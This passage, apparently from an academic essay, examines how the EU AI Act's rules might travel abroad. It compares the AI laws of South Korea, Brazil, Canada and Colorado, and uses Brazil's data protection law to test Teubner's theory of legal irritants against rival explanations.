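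Kaminski and Selbst argue that the AI Act is "not well-designed to be exported", and they contrast it with the GDPR. Some European countries had data protection laws from the 1970s, and an EU directive followed in the 1990s, so companies and regulators already knew the system when the GDPR replaced the directive. The GDPR also gives other countries a reason to adopt similar law, because it restricts transfers of personal data to countries whose protection the EU has not found adequate. The AI Act took three years to draft, had no earlier directive to build on and contains no such incentive. Kaminski and Selbst add that pressure to deregulate is growing in Europe and the United States.

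Some of these points explain why countries may not want to copy the Act, and others explain why a copy might not work. Teubner's theory is mainly about the second problem. We can infer little from the missing incentive about what would happen in a country that adopted the Act anyway.

### What would happen to conformity assessment abroad?

Suppose a country has no counterpart to CEN and CENELEC, no accredited assessors and no equivalent of the EU Charter. Local companies sell football stadiums software that identifies faces in a crowd, and the country's parliament copies the Act's rule on such software. The analysis that follows is an inference from the Act's text and Teubner's theory.

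Lawyers would immediately have trouble applying the copied rule, which lets a company assess its own software only if it follows published standards or specifications. The country has none, so every company would need an outside assessor, but the country has no assessors either. Read literally, the rule bans software that parliament meant to permit under conditions.

The government has several options, each of which keeps the term "conformity assessment" but changes what the law requires. It can write the specifications itself, but they would then be administrative rules that companies may challenge in court, rather than standards negotiated with industry. It can recognise certificates from European assessors, but it would then rely on bodies it does not supervise. Or it can let all companies assess themselves, which removes the outside check.

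Someone must also judge whether the remaining risk to fundamental rights is acceptable. Without the Charter, lawyers would turn to the national constitution. If that constitution binds only the state, a court might hold that the duty protects people the police identify but not fans a private stadium turns away. If it contains a strong right to privacy that also binds companies, the same wording could impose a stricter duty than it does in Europe.

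The stadiums' suppliers would treat the rule as a cost. In Europe, a supplier can take part in standard-setting and help shape the rules it will have to follow, as firms did in the negotiated system that Teubner described in Germany. In the copying country, a multinational could reuse the documents it had prepared for the EU. A local supplier might buy a report from a consultancy. It might also redesign its product to confirm the identity of one ticket holder at a time, because the Act does not class such verification as high-risk.

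If enough suppliers bought reports, the consultancies' templates would become the working standard, although no public body had approved them. Stadium owners and insurers might start to require such reports in their contracts. If the software then mistook a fan for someone on a banned list and the fan sued, a judge would have to decide whether the report showed that the supplier had taken enough care. The templates would gain legal force if the judge accepted the report as proof; otherwise, suppliers would have to consult their lawyers again.

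Copying the EU rule on hiring software would cause less disruption. The rule allows makers to assess their own compliance, so the duty could apply from the first day. But without standards or a capable regulator, it might produce little more than paperwork.

The example suggests that different parts of the Act will travel differently:

- **Vocabulary, risk tiers and labelling duties should travel easily.** A parliament can define "high-risk" in a schedule to a statute, and an official can check whether a chatbot identifies itself by opening the chatbot. In Teubner's terms, the coupling is loose.
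- **Conformity assessment and harmonised standards should not.** They depend on continuing work by committees, assessors and regulators, so countries without those institutions will probably drop these parts or rebuild them around what they have.

This expectation would be wrong if several countries without such institutions adopted the assessment duty and ran it much as the EU does. It differs from that of Siegmann and Anderljung, who thought trade would help spread the high-risk requirements themselves.

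This argument would also be weaker if the standards are less European than the Act suggests. Kaminski and Selbst point out that world trade rules push standard-setters towards international standards, which American and Chinese organisations are active in writing. If the EU ends up relying largely on international standards, other countries could adopt them without creating their own equivalent of CEN, though they would still need people able to judge whether a product met the standards.

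The parts of the Act that other countries can easily adopt are also poor evidence of EU influence. Almada notes that the Act took its definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Another country's law may therefore share the definition because both laws borrowed from the OECD. Regulation by risk is also common outside Europe. Stronger evidence would be a shared detail with no other likely origin, such as the Act's list of high-risk fields, or a drafting record in which legislators name the EU as their model.

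## What have other countries made of the EU's AI rules?

Since the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, legislators in South Korea, Brazil, Canada and the US state of Colorado have written broad AI laws of their own. South Korea's is the only one in force. Canada's bill died in Parliament, Colorado repealed its law before it took effect, and Brazil's lower house has not yet voted on its bill.

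Such a law can come to differ from the EU's in two ways. Legislators may change a rule while drafting it, because they want something different or need votes. Or, after the rule passes, judges, regulators and companies may turn it into something its drafters did not plan. Teubner's central claim concerns the second kind of change. Changes made in drafting fit his theory, but they also fit nearly every other theory, since nobody doubts that parliaments amend what they borrow. The four AI laws offer plenty of evidence about drafting but very little about what happens after enactment, for which Brazil's 2018 data protection law provides a longer record.

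### What legislators borrowed and changed

| | South Korea | Brazil | Canada | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law or bill | AI Basic Act | Bill 2338/2023 | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | SB 24-205 |
| Shared with the EU | Extra duties for listed uses and for very large models | Risk tiers and a list of prohibited uses | Extra duties for "high-impact" systems | Duties for makers and users of "high-risk" systems |
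| Main supervisor | Ministry of Science and ICT | Data protection authority, with sector regulators | Industry minister | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 30 million won (about $20,000) | R$50 million or 2% of revenue | C$25 million or 5% of global revenue | $20,000 per violation |
| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 2026, with fines suspended | Passed by the Senate, pending in the Chamber of Deputies | Died in January 2025 | Replaced in May 2026 |

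Canada's government was the most open about the sources for its AI bill. In a 2023 paper on the bill, it said it had designed the key definitions to align with international norms, and it listed the EU's proposal alongside the OECD's principles and an American framework for managing AI risk. The bill left the definition of "high-impact" systems to later regulations. Critics objected that nobody could tell what it covered, so the minister offered to add seven categories of them to the bill. Most, such as hiring and biometrics, resembled categories on the EU's list. One covered software that moderates or ranks online content, which the EU regulates mainly through a separate law.

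The Canadian bill lapsed when the prime minister suspended Parliament on 6 January 2025. It was part of a larger package that included a disputed reform of privacy law, so its failure is weak evidence of how Canadian courts or companies would have received the AI rules.

In Brazil, a commission of jurists wrote the original text in 2022, and a commentary published by RedeGN describes it as strongly inspired by the EU proposal. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD (2024), asked senators to mention generated content in the definition of an AI system because the OECD's and the EU's definitions did. This request is the most direct evidence of copying in any of the four cases, although here too the EU was not the only model.

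Brazilian legislators also added a good deal. By June 2024 the bill had rules on civil liability and on the rights of people affected by AI, according to Inside Global Tech's *Key Vote Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024). It would also make AI developers pay copyright holders, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). The EU's Act requires no such payment. FairNow's *What is Brazil AI Bill 2338/2023?* gives the maximum fine as R$50 million or 2% of revenue, which follows the ceiling in Brazil's data protection law. In the EU, breaches of most duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

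Brazil's existing institutions also shaped the supervision. Sector regulators would keep the main role and a new national system would cover the gaps, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) and its other coverage. One senator proposed giving employers' confederations three seats in that system, according to a Senado Federal committee report. Kahn-Freund expected organised interests of this kind to complicate a transfer. In 2026 the bill was due to return to the Chamber with a companion bill from the government to create the system, according to Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026). The second bill was probably needed because Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose laws that create or reorganise executive bodies.

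Brazil's Senate approved the main AI bill on 10 December 2024. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an early vote because the rapporteur had not finished his report and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The following month the Chamber put off the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

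Evidence of EU influence on South Korea is more circumstantial. Eichen, in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, describes the law as following the EU and Colorado acts. It imposes extra duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, and separate safety duties on the most powerful systems. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can be subject to both. Unlike the EU, however, South Korea prohibits no uses outright. Its safety duties apply only to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Korean officials seem to have followed Washington on this point, since President Biden had used the same figure in a 2023 executive order.

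Like the EU's law, Colorado's used the terms "high-risk" and "deployer" (a company that uses an AI system), but its closest model was a bill in Connecticut. Its main duty was also American in character, since companies had to take reasonable care to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about matters like jobs, housing and credit. A company could defend itself partly by showing that it followed a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

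None of the four laws reproduced the EU's system of harmonised standards, approved assessors and CE marks. That fits the expectation that these parts would work poorly in other legal systems. But legislators left them out before any judge or company had to deal with them, so they may just have preferred simpler rules.

### What happened after the votes in Seoul and Denver

The Korean law passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. In the meantime the Ministry of Science and ICT wrote a decree to fill in the details. Some companies wanted it to suspend the duties altogether. In *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, Yoo (2025) reported that the ministry refused but promised flexible enforcement. According to Yoo (2026), the ministry will not impose fines for at least a year, will generally not open investigations during that time, and has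 set up a support desk for companies.

IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the decree neutralised the law. It quotes ministry documents that describe the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The government also changed the name of the main oversight body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee. Even after the grace period, officials will start with corrective orders. A company risks a fine mainly if it ignores such an order, fails to appoint a local representative or fails to tell users that they are dealing with AI.

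These changes are poor evidence of irritation, even though they came after enactment, because a ministry that had always wanted a light law was using the powers the legislature gave it. Teubner's process would begin only if Korean companies changed their products or contracts in response to the duties and courts ruled on the results. Little of either is likely to have happened during a year without enforcement.

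Colorado's AI law, SB 24-205, drew objections before anyone had to comply with it. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but asked legislators to revisit it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators could not agree on a revision in 2025 and postponed the start date from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Department of Justice then challenged the law's constitutionality, and a federal court stayed enforcement in April 2026, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026).

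On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). DLA Piper (2026) found that the new law largely keeps the old definition of a "consequential decision" but leaves discrimination to existing state law. Companies must tell people when they use AI for such a decision, and people can ask for a human review of an unfavourable result (Mondaq, *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement of Its Landmark AI*). The campaign group EPIC objected that legislators had removed important safety and testing requirements (*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on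 Transparency*, 2026).

Teubner allowed for outright rejection, and Colorado comes close to it. But the state's law was only partly foreign, and its opponents defeated it through lobbying and a constitutional challenge before judges could give "high-risk" or "reasonable care" a local meaning. Its replacement looks more like the result of ordinary politics than of two fields of society slowly adjusting to each other.

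### Brazil's data protection law

Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, is a better test because courts and regulators have applied it for several years. Crum lists it as a notable example of the GDPR's influence. It resembles the GDPR in its core concepts, individual rights and reach over foreign companies. Legislators made some changes in drafting, such as adding the protection of credit as a legal ground for processing personal data, but kept the European structure.

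The first difficulty was the regulator. Congress had provided for an independent authority, but President Michel Temer vetoed it when he signed the law in August 2018, arguing that only the president could propose such a body. The same constitutional rule probably explains the second AI bill. Temer then created an authority inside the president's office, although the European model requires full independence. The authority gained formal autonomy in 2022. The main parts of the law took effect in September 2020 and its penalties in August 2021.

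Brazil also changed a right concerning automated decisions after enacting it. The GDPR lets people demand that a human intervene in certain decisions made entirely by computer, and Brazil's 2018 law similarly gave people a right to review by a person. In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed a provision that would have kept the human reviewer, arguing that it would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and interfere with credit scoring. People can still ask for a review, but another program may carry it out. Economic pressure did change the meaning of an imported right in this case, though through a veto rather than the courts.

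Brazilian court rulings provide the evidence closest to Teubner's account. In March 2023 a panel of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, the final court for most federal law, denied compensation to an electricity customer whose ordinary personal data had leaked, because the customer had not proved any harm. Two months later the EU's Court of Justice also held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to damages, so the law was converging at that point. But in 2025 another panel of the Brazilian court presumed that harm had occurred when an insurer leaked a customer's sensitive data. Brazilian judges had long presumed harm in some consumer disputes, and the panel applied that idea to a law drawn from Europe, where claimants must prove their damage.

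Brazil's constitutional law also changed. In May 2020, before the LGPD was in force, the Supreme Federal Court suspended an emergency measure that required telephone companies to give customers' details to the national statistics agency. The justices treated data protection as a separate fundamental right, and Congress wrote that right into the constitution in 2022. The EU had the right in its Charter before it adopted the GDPR. The LGPD may have prompted the change in Brazil, but the justices also relied on existing constitutional rights to privacy.

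Much of the evidence still points to convergence. In July 2024 the ANPD ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI, then lifted the order in August after the company promised more transparency and an easier way to object. Meta had paused similar plans in Europe in June at the Irish regulator's request. In September 2025 the European Commission published a draft decision that Brazil's data protection was adequate, which means it must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's.

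The LGPD therefore supports a modest version of Teubner's thesis. Brazilian lawyers connected a European rule to domestic doctrines its drafters had not had in mind, and the results differ in places. The LGPD gives much less support to the idea that common rules mainly produce new divergence. The judgments also don't show how far ordinary businesses changed how they handle data, which is half of what his theory is about.

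### Rival explanations

Crum's account of learning among governments, which he calls experimentalist governance, makes two predictions that Teubner's does not. The first is that regulators will watch each other's results and converge on whatever works, except where conditions differ structurally. The second is that the EU will revise its own rules in light of experience abroad. Teubner would expect courts and companies to interpret and apply a rule differently even after every government had learned the same lesson.

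Governments seem to be watching one another. South Korea's has said it will adapt its rules in light of trends in the United States, the EU and Japan, according to Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links Colorado's rewrite to the same worries about overregulation that led the EU to delay its high-risk duties. But those duties had produced no results that others could learn from. Doubt about them spread instead, which is a weaker kind of learning than Crum has in mind. He also thought other countries might well copy the EU's outright bans, since these are among its clearest rules, but of the four, only Brazil's bill has a comparable list.

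Domestic industrial policy explains South Korea's approach better. If industrial policy drives the rules, a government will soften any rule that burdens an industry it wants to build, whatever the country's legal tradition, and may tighten the rule once local companies are strong. In September 2025 the Korean ministry presented its draft decree as "minimum necessary regulation", as Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported. The Act also sets up a policy centre to help develop the AI industry, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Teubner also gives the economy a large role, but he expects it to act on law through the way companies are organised and do business, whereas in South Korea officials chose to promote growth.

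If US pressure were the main cause, laws would weaken when Washington objected and survive when it didn't. Colorado fits this pattern, since the Justice Department joined the lawsuit and President Trump had issued an order against state AI laws. But Colorado is a US state, so its case shows little about pressure on foreign governments. The Canadian bill died two weeks before Trump returned to office. South Korea put its law into force on schedule a year into his term, although its light enforcement may partly reflect a wish to avoid a dispute with Washington.

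If limited state capacity explains the differences, a copied law should stay much the same on paper while enforcement lags, and the gap should close as the regulator gains staff and money. The early years of Brazil's LGPD fit this pattern. The regulator issued its first fine in July 2023, charging a small telemarketing company R$14,400, and a year later it was confronting Meta. Teubner's theory predicts lasting differences even between two well-funded regulators, and the rulings on presumed harm may be an example. Limited capacity does not explain South Korea's choice to wait, because its state is wealthy and capable.

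ITIF, a US think tank critical of EU technology rules, and its Center for Data Innovation accuse the EU of regulatory imperialism. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* argues that countries copy EU digital law because they depend on EU trade and data. If so, copying should be closest where dependence is greatest, whether or not the rules suit local needs. Data protection gives the argument some support. Japan had to accept supplementary rules before the EU would recognise its law as adequate, and ITIF cites a study in which countries with that recognition increased their digital trade by up to 14%.

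ITIF's evidence of harm is weaker. ITIF attributes a 9.1% fall in South Africa's output to restrictions on data, but the figure covers 2013 to 2018, and the GDPR applied only from May 2018. The charge is harder to sustain for AI, because the AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's limits on data transfers. Brazil's senators have also spent years arguing over copyright and the role of their own regulators, which suggests that Brussels is not dictating their decisions.

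Coercion may explain why a country adopts a rule, but it doesn't determine what happens to the rule afterwards, as the good faith test showed in England.
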